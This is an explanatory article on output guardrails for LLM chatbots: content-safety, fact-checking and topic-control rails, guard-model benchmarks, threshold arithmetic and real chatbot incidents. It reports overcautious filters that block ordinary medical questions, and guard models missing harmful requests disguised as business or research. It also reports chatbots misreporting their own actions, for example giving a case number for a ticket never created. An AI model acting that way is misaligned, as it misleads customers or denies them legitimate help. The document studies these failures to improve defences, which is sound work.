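# Filtering LLM answers with several output rails: content safety, fact-checking and topic control

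## What output rails are and what each one catches

An output rail is a check that an application runs on a language model's answer before or while the user receives it, together with the action that follows if the answer fails. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, which is a problem for a company that wants its chatbot to answer only questions about parcels or plane tickets. The chatbot may explain something dangerous, invent a refund policy, or do a visitor's programming exercise at the company's expense.

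Detecting harmful content, unsupported claims and off-topic answers takes different evidence, so an application can use a separate checker, or rail, for each. A content-safety rail classifies an answer as harmful or not using a written list of harm categories. A fact-checking rail tests whether the documents the application retrieved support the answer's claims. A topic-control rail tests whether a conversation or an answer stays within the subjects the application is meant to cover. An application's stack consists of all its rails and the rule that combines their results.

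### One question, from input to answer

In this example, a travel insurer has an assistant on its website. The insurer and all figures about it below are invented. A customer writes that a strike has grounded her flight and asks whether her policy pays for a hotel.

Her message first meets the input rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, part of the documentation for its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes how an input rail can reject the message, which ends the processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The application then searches its knowledge base, the documents it treats as its source of truth. For the insurer these are policy wordings and claims guides, and the search might return the clause on travel delay and a page of exclusions. A retrieval rail can then discard a passage. The application puts the question and the remaining passages into one prompt,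 and the LLM drafts an answer saying that the policy pays up to €150 a night once the delay passes twelve hours.

Now the output rails run. The content-safety rail sends the draft, often along with the question, to a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to judge text against a policy. The draft about hotels passes because it contains nothing harmful. It also passes the topic-control rail because the assistant is meant to discuss travel insurance. This check can also run on the question alone, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists topic control among the common uses of input rails. The fact-checking rail compares the draft with the retrieved passages. If the clause sets the limit at €100, the draft should fail this check.

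Each checker returns a verdict, which can take several forms. The simplest harm check in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* asks an LLM a yes-or-no question about the answer. Dedicated content-safety models return safe or unsafe, and some also list the policies the text breaks. The fact check returns a number from 0 to 1, so it needs a threshold, the cut-off at which the checker reports a violation. In NVIDIA's example, a higher score means the answer is better supported, and the application refuses to answer if the score is below 0.5.

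The verdict then triggers an action. Blocking replaces the answer with a fixed message. Redacting removes one part, such as a stranger's phone number, and leaves the rest. The application can also have the answer rewritten, ask the LLM for a fresh draft, or hand the conversation to a person. A milder option is to deliver a doubtful answer with a warning attached, as NVIDIA's toolkit can. Microsoft's Foundry platform describes each control as a risk, a point at which to scan for it, and an action. It lets developers choose whether to block a model's output as well as label it. For the hotel question, a fresh draft is the obvious choice because a refusal does little to help a customer stranded at an airport, provided the new draft goes through the same checks.

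The checks also have to run last, just before the reply reaches the user, because a rail that checks only newly generated text will miss prewritten lines. In early 2026 Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking to customers about its "mother". The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) reports that the lines appear to have come from scripts that people had written years earlier, which were triggered when a customer typed something resembling a birthdate.

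### Why the checks sit outside the model

Much of this design, and the word "rail", comes from the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished embedded rails, which are trained into a model, from programmable rails, which a developer defines and a separate program enforces while the application runs. The toolkit's fact-checking and moderation rails were short prompts that asked an LLM for a yes or a no. For topic control, developers wrote dialogue flows in a small language called Colang, and the toolkit matched each user message to a flow and steered the reply accordingly, rather than using a classifier as modern topic rails do.

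An application developer has practical reasons to want the second kind of rail. The company that trains a general model teaches it to avoid widely recognised harms, but cannot know what a particular insurer covers or which subjects that insurer prefers to avoid. The insurer cannot easily retrain the model when a policy wording changes, but it can edit a rail and keep that rail when it switches to another model. Separate rails also make measurement easier, because engineers can feed the same answers to two checkers and compare the results.

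Rebedea and colleagues also had some evidence that the two kinds of protection work better together. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones by itself. With moderation rails on both input and output, the system blocked nearly 99% of them, along with 2% of the helpful prompts. Each rail used only a one-sentence prompt, but together they greatly reduced the share of harmful prompts that got through, from about 7% to about 1%. The model is long obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

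The same paper advises against using programmable rails alone, especially for safety. A rail that stops 90% of harmful answers lets 20 through a day if the model produces 200, and 200 through if a worse-trained model produces 2,000. The model therefore still needs safety training to reduce the number of violations the rails have to catch.

### What has gone wrong, and which rail was the relevant one

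Companies' chatbots have produced examples of every type. Kumma, a teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a recent example of one that gave harmful answers. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) reports that the toy explained how to light matches and discussed adult topics. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker after the consumer group PIRG published its findings, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

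A fact-checking rail has to test the claim an answer makes, not just search the source for its figures. In 2026 a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, which was exactly what he still owed on it. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). It withdrew the offer, then honoured it after media scrutiny, as OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) notes. If the figure came from the customer's file, a checker that only searched the file for it would have found it without testing the claim that the dealer would pay that amount.

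Other chatbots have made up whole policies. In April 2025, the support bot of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, told customers that a new login policy was causing unexpected logouts. The policy did not exist, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. In the best-known legal case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* gives the time limit as 90 days. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

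Off-topic answers are often just silly. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how Chipotle's ordering bot drew attention in March 2026 because it would write Python code. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reported a worse case, in which the clothing retailer Gap's shopping assistant answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

The table shows which rails may catch each type of answer. "Target" means the rail is meant to catch that type, and "by accident" means the rail may stop such an answer for another reason.

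| Violation | Content-safety rail | Fact-checking rail | Topic-control rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on the written list (dangerous instructions to a child) | Target | By accident, if no document supports the answer | By accident, if the subject is outside the permitted ones |
| Harm that nobody put on the list | Rarely | By accident | By accident |
| Claim without support in the documents (an invented login policy) | No | Target | No, the subject is permitted |
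| Claim that repeats an error in a document | No | No | No |
| Harmless answer on a foreign subject (Python from a burrito bot) | No | By accident | Target |
| False report of an action (a made-up ticket number) | No | By accident | No |

A fact-checking rail can miss the problems in two of these rows, though people tend to assume it catches them. An answer is grounded when the retrieved documents support it, but a grounded answer can still be false. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a subscriber to the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap who received an email that mistakenly listed 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48. The subscriber asked about the price increase, and the company's AI agent confirmed it. If that email was among the texts the agent worked from, a fact-checking rail would have passed the reply.

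Mitchell also reports that Facebook's support agent gave a user a case number for a ticket it had never created. A checker would have to query the ticket system to catch this, because no policy document could show whether a ticket exists.

### Blocking by list and blocking by permission

The accidental catches happen because a content-safety rail blocks only what is on its list of forbidden content. One example prompt in NVIDIA's catalogue, written for Google's guard model ShieldGemma, lists four categories: hate speech, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and harassment. A topic-control rail instead allows only subjects the application may discuss, and a fact-checking rail allows only claims the application's documents support, so both can block a harmful answer even if nobody foresaw that kind of harm.

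The Information's reporter found that a chatbot on the website of AutoRabit, a firm that helps software developers manage application code, recommended a smaller dose for first-time users when asked about psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that answer is harmful, and a guard model might well classify it as cautious advice. A topic-control rail could reject the answer whether or not it is harmful, because it has nothing to do with application code.

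The insurer benefits in the same way. Suppose a customer asks how to shift the timing of heart medication across time zones, and the assistant makes up a schedule. A content-safety rail that checks only ShieldGemma's four categories could easily miss this. The topic-control rail should stop it as medical advice, and the fact-checking rail should stop it because no policy wording mentions dosing.

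However, blocking by permission also stops harmless answers that nobody foresaw, such as a sentence of sympathy with no source in the documents or a remark about the weather at the customer's destination. It gives little protection against harm within the permitted subject. For example, the topic-control rail would pass advice on padding a baggage claim because the advice is about travel insurance. The insurer therefore needs to include fraud on its harm list or hope that the fact-checking rail blocks the answer.

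### How a rail fails

A rail can miss a violation, block a good answer, or fail to run. Engineers can reduce the first two errors with a more accurate checker, or trade one for the other by moving the threshold, but better accuracy does not prevent the third.

An outside observer can't tell whether a rail missed a bad answer or never ran. After the Kumma affair, Malwarebytes' *AI teddy bear for kids responds with sexual content* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the toy's safeguards were missing or had failed. The Gap case is clearer. Chai's *The Gap incident*, a post on another vendor's blog, reports that the company that supplied Gap's chatbot blamed a "bad actor" but admitted that someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails.

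Configuration mistakes can easily leave a rail inactive without anyone noticing. In NVIDIA's toolkit, the example fact-checking rail runs only on messages for which the application has turned on a particular variable, so that developers can skip small talk. If a developer forgets to turn it on, the rail is in the configuration file but never runs. Microsoft's platform has a groundedness check that works on models but not yet on agents, the systems that carry out tasks with tools. Attaching the check to an agent has no effect. An agent's own set of controls also fully overrides the set on the underlying model, so a protection that someone tested on the model may be missing once the agent goes live.

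### The rates, and why most blocks can be wrong

For a rail that does run, a few rates describe its judgement. The catch rate is the share of real violations that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through; together they make 100%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable answers that it blocks. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, a study from the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, write the last two for a harm check as conditional probabilities:

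- miss rate = P(accept | harmful)
- false-block rate = P(reject | safe)

Both rates measure how often the rail blocks or passes an answer, given whether the answer is actually bad. An engineer reading a log of blocked answers needs the reverse, the probability that an answer was bad given that the rail blocked it. That probability depends on both rates and on how common violations are, and in customer service they are rare.

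For example, suppose the insurer's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 200 are harmful, 600 lack support in the documents, 200 are off topic and 99,000 are acceptable. A content-safety rail with a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 0.5% stops 180 of the harmful answers and 495 of the acceptable ones. Only 180 of its 675 blocks, or about 27%, are therefore correct.

The other two rails have more violations to find between them, and higher false-block rates:

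| Rail (invented figures, per day) | Catch rate | Own violations stopped | Own violations missed | False-block rate | Acceptable answers stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 90% | 180 of 200 | 20 | 0.5% | 495 | 27% |
| Fact-checking | 80% | 480 of 600 | 120 | 3% | 2,970 | 14% |
| Topic control | 85% | 170 of 200 | 30 | 2% | 1,980 | 14% |

The topic-control rail in this example also catches 70% of the harmful answers (140 a day), and the last column counts those catches as correct. The calculation leaves out any other accidental catches.

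A test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, like the one Rebedea and colleagues used for their moderation rails, would not show any of this. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable answers, the insurer's content-safety rail would block 900 answers correctly and 5 wrongly, so 99% of its blocks would be right. The rail is the same as before, but the mix of answers has changed. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that benign queries are more common in real use, so overfiltering can severely damage usability.

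The share of right blocks follows from a short formula:

share right = (catch rate × violations) / (catch rate × violations + false-block rate × acceptable answers)

Because violations are this rare, false blocks dominate the denominator. Raising the content-safety rail's catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of its blocks that are correct only from 27% to 29%. Halving the false-block rate, to 0.25%, would increase that share to 42%. An engineer who wants fewer wrong refusals should therefore work on the false-block rate, even though vendors and managers are more likely to ask about the catch rate.

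Even with a share of 27%, the rail can be worth using, because it cuts harmful answers from 200 a day to 20 and blocks one acceptable answer in 200. Many companies would accept that tradeoff. The fact-checking rail is harder to judge, since it stops about six good answers for every unsupported one. Much depends on what the system does after a block. If it drafts a new answer, the customer waits a moment longer and may never notice. If it refuses outright, nearly 3,000 people a day are denied an answer that was fine. If it sends blocked answers to a human reviewer, someone has to read all 3,450.

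### Coverage and redundancy

Specialised rails mostly add coverage, which is the range of violation types for which a stack has at least one checker. They add less redundancy, which means that two or more checkers can catch the same violation. Three rails therefore don't usually provide three chances to catch each bad answer.

In the insurer's case, 800 of the day's 1,000 violations are of types that the content-safety rail doesn't check for. Adding the fact-checking rail stops 480 of these, and adding the topic-control rail stops another 170. Together, the three rails stop 830 violations of the types they target. Overlap between rails contributes far less. The topic-control rail also catches 140 harmful answers, but the content-safety rail already stops at least 120 of them, so the overlap adds at most 20 to the total. The actual number depends on whether the two rails miss the same harmful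 answers.

Output rails also catch only the problems they target. In January 2024, the chatbot of DPD, a parcel company, wrote a poem about its own uselessness and described DPD as the worst delivery firm in the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). It also swore at the customer's request, which a ban on abusive language would have caught. The poem is harder to catch, because it harms nobody and DPD is arguably the one subject that a DPD chatbot should discuss. Personal data and copyrighted text are also hard to catch with these rails, and Microsoft lists each as a separate risk with its own controls.

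Overlap between rails matters most when one of them stops running. Suppose the insurer's application lets answers through when a check cannot finish. If the content-safety rail goes down for a day, the topic-control rail still catches 140 of the 200 harmful answers. If the fact-checking rail goes down instead, no other rail checks answers against the policy wordings, and up to 600 customers receive an answer about their cover that the documents do not support.

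## Setting up the content-safety rail

In most applications, the content-safety rail uses a guard model to check answers for harmful content. The developer picks the model and the harms to check for, then sets the score at which the rail blocks an answer.

### From draft answer to verdict

The application first builds a prompt for the guard model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, reprints the template for one of NVIDIA's guard models. The template describes the task, lists 23 categories of harm, and gives the conversation. It ends with the required reply format, which consists of a safe-or-unsafe rating for the user's message, another for the answer, and the names of any categories the text violates. An output rail acts on the rating of the answer.

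The choice of category list affects which answers the guard model can flag. NVIDIA's list includes unauthorized advice and fraud, which ShieldGemma's four categories leave out, so a guard model using it can flag both the invented medication schedule and the tip on padding a baggage claim.

A yes-or-no verdict can also yield a score. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each choice it computes a raw number for every candidate. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, the technical report on a guard model from the French company Mistral, turn two of those numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

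s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw numbers for "yes" and "no" when the question is, for example, whether the text promotes violence. The score is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.88 if z_yes is larger by 2. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5. The same calculation works for a model that answers "unsafe" or "safe", as long as the software running it exposes the token probabilities.

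This score reflects the model's confidence in the label "violation", not how severe the violation is, so a mild insult can score 0.99.

### Why the question goes in with the answer

A guard model that receives only the answer can't always distinguish useful advice from advice on fraud. Suppose the insurer's assistant replies, "Yes, and you won't need a receipt." That is useful if the customer asked about claiming for a short taxi ride, but it is advice on fraud if she asked about claiming for a camera she never owned.

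The user's request can also mislead the guard model. A polite refusal is safe even when the request was harmful, but a rail that reacts to the request will block the refusal. Guard models therefore need training on harmful requests paired with refusals. In one of Shieldstral's training examples, a user asks how to make a weapon at home and the assistant declines. The guard model has to learn to classify this response as not promoting violence. WildGuard, an older guard model from the research institute AI2, returns separate judgements on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful.

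### Four designs

Some guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, learn a fixed list of harms during training. Qwen3Guard gives both a harm category and a risk level for prompts and answers (Qwen, 2025). The risk levels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and the developer decides whether "controversial" counts as a violation. Models with a fixed list are easy to install but hard to adapt. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, and that a model with a built-in list needs retraining to handle the two cases differently.

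A second group of models reads the policy at run time. It includes Shieldstral, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the NVIDIA model accepts either a free-form policy or a list of custom categories, and uses a default list if it receives neither. The insurer could ask a model in this group, "Does this answer help the customer make a false claim?"

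Following an unfamiliar policy takes training of its own. Calvi and colleagues measured it with F1, a common score that combines the catch rate with precision, the share of a checker's flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public safety data, reached an F1 of 61.1% on categories absent from its training data. F1 rose to 84.4% after generated examples were added, each pairing a harmful text with one question about the harm it contained and another about a related harm. On a separate test of custom policies, the finished model scored 91.3%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times larger and writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 94.1%.

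Policies close to the insurer's business seem harder for the models than general ones. Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.91 on custom safety policies but 0.84 on finance and 0.86 on tax, and Granite Guardian 3.3 scored 0.83 on both finance and tax. Turning on Nemotron's written reasoning raised its tax score to 0.89 but lowered its safety score to 0.86, so a developer has to test that setting on the actual policy.

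Microsoft's content filter is a multi-class classifier that sorts harm into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. These ratings let a developer choose how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, which a probability does not. A travel insurer has to discuss riots and terror attacks, for example, so it might block violence only from medium upwards but sexual content from low upwards. The filter's weakness is again its short list of harms, which omits fraud and medical advice.

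Finally, a developer can write a policy into the prompt of any general LLM and ask for a verdict. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard is also a good pattern here. It separates a request for harmful content from a "benign mention" in news, fiction or education, gives six correctly labeled examples, and forbids the model to follow instructions inside the text it is judging. Prompting a general LLM is the quickest way to try out an unusual policy, but doing so for every answer can be expensive.

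### Current models and their scores

Guard models released in 2026 include Shieldstral, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and, in November, Iris Content Guard from the company Reflection. Iris takes the fixed-list design further than most. It returns a score for each of 14 categories in a single pass, without taking a policy as input or generating text.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) compares Iris with seven other models on 4,338 answers, 1,040 of them harmful. Each answer came with its question, and a panel of three LLMs had labelled the answers. The table shows results for answers only, except in the compute column, which averages over requests and answers and is scaled so that Iris is 1.

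| Model | Design | F1 | Safe answers flagged, default setting | Harmful answers caught, at most 5% of safe ones flagged | Compute per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Fixed list | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Fixed list | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Fixed list | 64.1% | 1.7% | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| Shieldstral 3B | Run-time policy | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
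| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Run-time policy | 67.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Run-time policy | 64.7% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General model | 81.3% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General model | 80.3% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General model | 78.6% | 12.2% | 39.5% | 14.2 |

The test favored Iris because Reflection wrote it and trained Iris on the policy behind the labels. Most of the other models were given that policy only in the prompt, and Qwen3Guard was never given it. On four public sets of user requests with their original labels, Shieldstral averaged 81.9% and Iris 81.6%. Reflection built Iris to review stored conversations in English, so a company that wants to use it to block live answers should run its own trial first.

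GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model, has the second-best F1 in the table. At its default setting, it flagged 11% of safe answers, and its F1 and false-flag rate together imply that it caught about 92% of harmful ones. When Ovalle and colleagues capped false flags at 5%, it caught 48%. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores very near 0 or 1, so many wrong flags score as high as correct ones, and a threshold strict enough to remove the wrong flags also removes many of the correct ones.

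Like the share of blocks that are right, F1 depends on the mix of answers in the test. Almost a quarter of the test answers were harmful, compared with one in 500 at the invented insurer. If Iris had the same default error rates there, it would block about 190 harmful answers a day along with more than 5,700 good ones, and its F1 would fall from 89% to about 6%. The real outcome should be much better, because the test deliberately includes borderline material, while most of the insurer's customers ask about cancelled flights. Developers therefore can't use somebody else's benchmark to determine the false-block rate for their own application.

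Scores also don't carry over well between benchmarks. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B tied at 84.9% on the public text benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues used, but they score 71.0% and 67.9% in the table above.

### Cost and speed

Safety models that use similar amounts of compute can take very different times to return a verdict. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B used only 1.5 times as much compute as Shieldstral, but it wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per verdict and Shieldstral wrote one. At an assumed speed of 200 tokens a second, that takes almost nine seconds, which is a long delay for an answer about a hotel. The low-effort setting reduces the average to 146 tokens, but it also lowers the catch rate at the 5% limit from 35% to 26%. More reasoning doesn't always help, since Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful answers at low effort (57%) than at high effort (40%).

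In autumn 2026 vendors began to sell a faster alternative, the "decision model", which returns a quick verdict without writing or reasoning. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, covers Microsoft's entry, which competes with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. The software company Red Hat has benchmarked Jev against its own guardrails. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, considers safety performance, cost and latency together. Buyers should do the same, because a low price doesn't make up for too many wrong verdicts. Smith makes much the same point about speed and adds that calibration matters, meaning that about eight in ten answers scored 0.8 should be violations.

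Hardware need not be a great obstacle. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral AI.

### Choosing the threshold

Ovalle and colleagues recommend that developers start from the default threshold and then adjust it on labelled answers from their own application. People label a sample of answers, each paired with its question, and the guard model scores them. The developer then calculates the catch rate and false-block rate at every possible threshold.

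Suppose the insurer does this and finds two candidate thresholds. The higher one catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable ones, as in the running example. The lower one catches 97% and wrongly blocks 2%.

| Invented figures, per day | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 180 | 194 | +14 |
| Harmful answers missed | 20 | 6 | −14 |
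| Acceptable answers stopped | 495 | 1,980 | +1,485 |
| Share of these blocks that are right | 27% | 9% | −18 points |

Lowering the threshold would catch 14 more harmful answers, but it would also block 106 more good answers for each of them. The insurer should therefore lower it only if letting one harmful answer reach a customer is worse than wrongly blocking 106 good ones. The average over all blocks at the lower threshold is much smaller, at about ten good answers for every harmful one, but it includes blocks that the higher threshold would make anyway.

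It probably is for instructions that could kill someone, but it is not for a rude remark. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category when the model supplies separate scores. The insurer could also refuse only the answers that score above the higher threshold and have the assistant redraft the 1,499 that fall between the two.

Small samples make these rates less certain than they look. If the rail wrongly blocks 5 of 1,000 acceptable answers, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The insurer could therefore be blocking anywhere from 160 to 1,150 acceptable answers a day. The catch rate is even harder to measure, because 1,000 answers drawn at random would contain about two harmful ones. The insurer has to collect or write harmful examples, and the measured catch rate then depends on how closely they resemble the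 real ones.

### New prompts and longer inputs

Public test sets are poor substitutes for such examples, partly because guard models may have trained on them or on something very similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which disguised a harmful request as business or research. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

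These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public set contained about 500 harmless prompts and the new set about ten. Qwen3Guard's drop remains after correcting for this with the study's own accuracy figures. It caught roughly 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones. Most of Llama Guard 3 8B's reported drop, from 51.1% to 24.8%, disappears. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, and the harmless prompts had raised its public score.

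Training-data contamination is one explanation, but Young accepts that the study cannot prove it and that the new prompts may just be different or harder. Some are hard for people to judge too. In one, a caller who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, and a guard model given only this sentence could reasonably pass it. An output rail has more information because it also receives the assistant's answer, which shows whether the assistant gave the procedure away. The study tested only prompts, so it shows that a high benchmark score may not hold when the wording changes, but not how far an output rail's catch rate would fall.

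Young also found that two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B, an earlier NVIDIA model, did this 13.6% of the time, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did it 11.1% of the time. The code that reads the verdict should therefore accept only the expected labels and treat any other output as a failed check. If it only searches for the word "unsafe", it will pass harmful instructions that don't contain that word.

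Even harmless extra text can change a verdict. This matters for the insurer because its application combines policy clauses and the customer's question in one prompt, and a developer might easily send that whole prompt to the rail. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on three versions of Llama Guard and two general gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards. They collected 54,179 answers to harmful questions from eight LLMs. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the plain question and once with the question plus five passages from Wikipedia.

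On average, the verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases, ranging from 5% to 15% across the five guards. The researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. If that sample is representative, the passages made about 5.4% of verdicts wrong and corrected about 3%, a net loss in accuracy of a little over two percentage points. This modest average loss adds to the guard's ordinary errors.

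Using fewer passages would not help much, since a single one caused most of the flips. gpt-oss-20B, the least stable of the five models, had a flip rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Asking the model to reason harder or warning it about the extra context helped only marginally. The simplest remedy is to give the content-safety rail the customer's question and the answer, and keep the retrieved passages for the fact-checking rail. The models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, so a developer using a newer one can repeat the experiment by scoring the same few hundred answers with and without passages.

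### What replaces a blocked answer

A content-safety rail can catch nearly all dangerous questions and still block harmless ones. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal drug interactions, and added 1,000 ordinary questions from medical exams. Llama Guard 3 1B, used as an input filter, blocked 1,085 of the dangerous questions, but also 6.4% or 7.4% of the ordinary ones (the paper gives both figures), including one about which drugs relieve respiratory distress in palliative care. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost none of the ordinary questions but caught only 46% of the dangerous ones.

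The researchers then had an LLM grade the replies that users would receive. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the dangerous questions without a filter and 0.1% with it. "Refusal adequacy", which measures whether a refusal prevents the harm, rose from 98.1 to 99.8. But "safe helpfulness", which measures whether the reply also offers a safe alternative, fell from 96.2 to 1.3, because the filter replaced nearly all of the model's own refusals, which had pointed people towards proper help, with a stock refusal.

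The filter was a poor trade for this model but a much better one for Mistral 7B, where it cut the share of questions that got unsafe replies from 38.9% to 0.1%. A developer should therefore check how the model behaves without the filter before deciding how strict the rail should be.

Li and colleagues tested filters that check the user's question. A rail that checks the answer may do better, because if the assistant has already written a careful refusal with a crisis number in it, the guard model can rate that answer safe and let it through. When the rail does block an answer, the fixed message can also direct the user to help. The insurer's message could include the number of its emergency assistance line, which costs nothing to add and helps a customer in trouble far more than "I can't help with that."

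### Harm the rail cannot see

Even a perfect guard model would pass a polite answer that gives the wrong hotel allowance, or a harmless answer that has nothing to do with insurance.

The rail can also miss harms outside its list of categories. For instance, none of Microsoft's four categories covers telling a customer with chest pains to finish the claim form before calling a doctor. The insurer can add a category once someone has thought of the harm, which takes minutes if the model reads its policy at run time.

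Adding a category for "wrong statements about cover" would achieve much less, because the guard model receives only the question and the answer and can't check from them what the policy pays.

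## Setting up the fact-checking rail

Unlike the content-safety rail, the fact-checking rail also receives the passages the application retrieved, so it can block an answer that invents a rule, like the one Air Canada was held liable for.

A thorough rail splits the answer into claims and finds passages relevant to each one. It then scores how well the passages support each claim, combines the scores, and blocks, corrects or flags the answer. Simpler rails check the whole answer at once.

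### Splitting the answer

A sentence can contain several claims, and only one may be wrong. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, gives an example from an interview about airline delays. A model summarised the interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The expert had accepted the part about weather and disputed only the part about labour. A checker that scores the sentence as a whole can easily miss the error.

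Splitting sentences into single facts multiplies the number of checks by two to four and does not reliably improve the verdicts. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each smaller claim comes with its own matching evidence, but can be useless or harmful when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the smaller claims are unreliable.

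The case for splitting a long answer into sentences is stronger. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that they sell, which combines the verdicts of three models. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported multi-sentence summaries of news articles, while one of its models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. The full system was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading one sentence at a time. The insurer can therefore start by treating each sentence as one claim and split further only where a sentence joins several facts, such as a payment limit and a deadline.

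Some sentences also need rewriting before they make sense alone. For example, "It pays up to €150" becomes "The travel-delay cover pays up to €150 a night". Such rewriting made no useful difference to scoring in *MiniCheck*, where each claim already came with its documents, but it matters if the application runs a new search for each claim.

### Finding the evidence

The fastest option is to reuse the passages the LLM received when it wrote the answer. A new search for each claim takes longer, but may find a clause the first search missed.

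If there are several passages, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score:

support for a claim = max over passages of score(passage, claim)

This works when a single passage is enough to settle the claim. In insurance policies it often isn't, because one page can exclude what another covers. Suppose the insurer's delay clause covers strikes, but its exclusions page rules out strikes announced before the customer booked. The claim "your policy covers this strike" scores highly against the delay clause, and because only the maximum score counts, the exclusion has no effect. The insurer should put both passages into one input, which MiniCheck's method also allows.

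### Three ways to score support

The scoring task is known as textual entailment, which means deciding whether a claim follows from a text. Researchers often distinguish a text that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't mention it. A fact-checking rail can treat the claim as unsupported in either case.

**A prompted self-check** needs no extra model. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* provides a prompt that gives an LLM the retrieved passages and the complete answer, and instructs it to judge whether the passages support the answer without using outside knowledge. The LLM replies only yes or no, so raising the toolkit's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 should not change the result.

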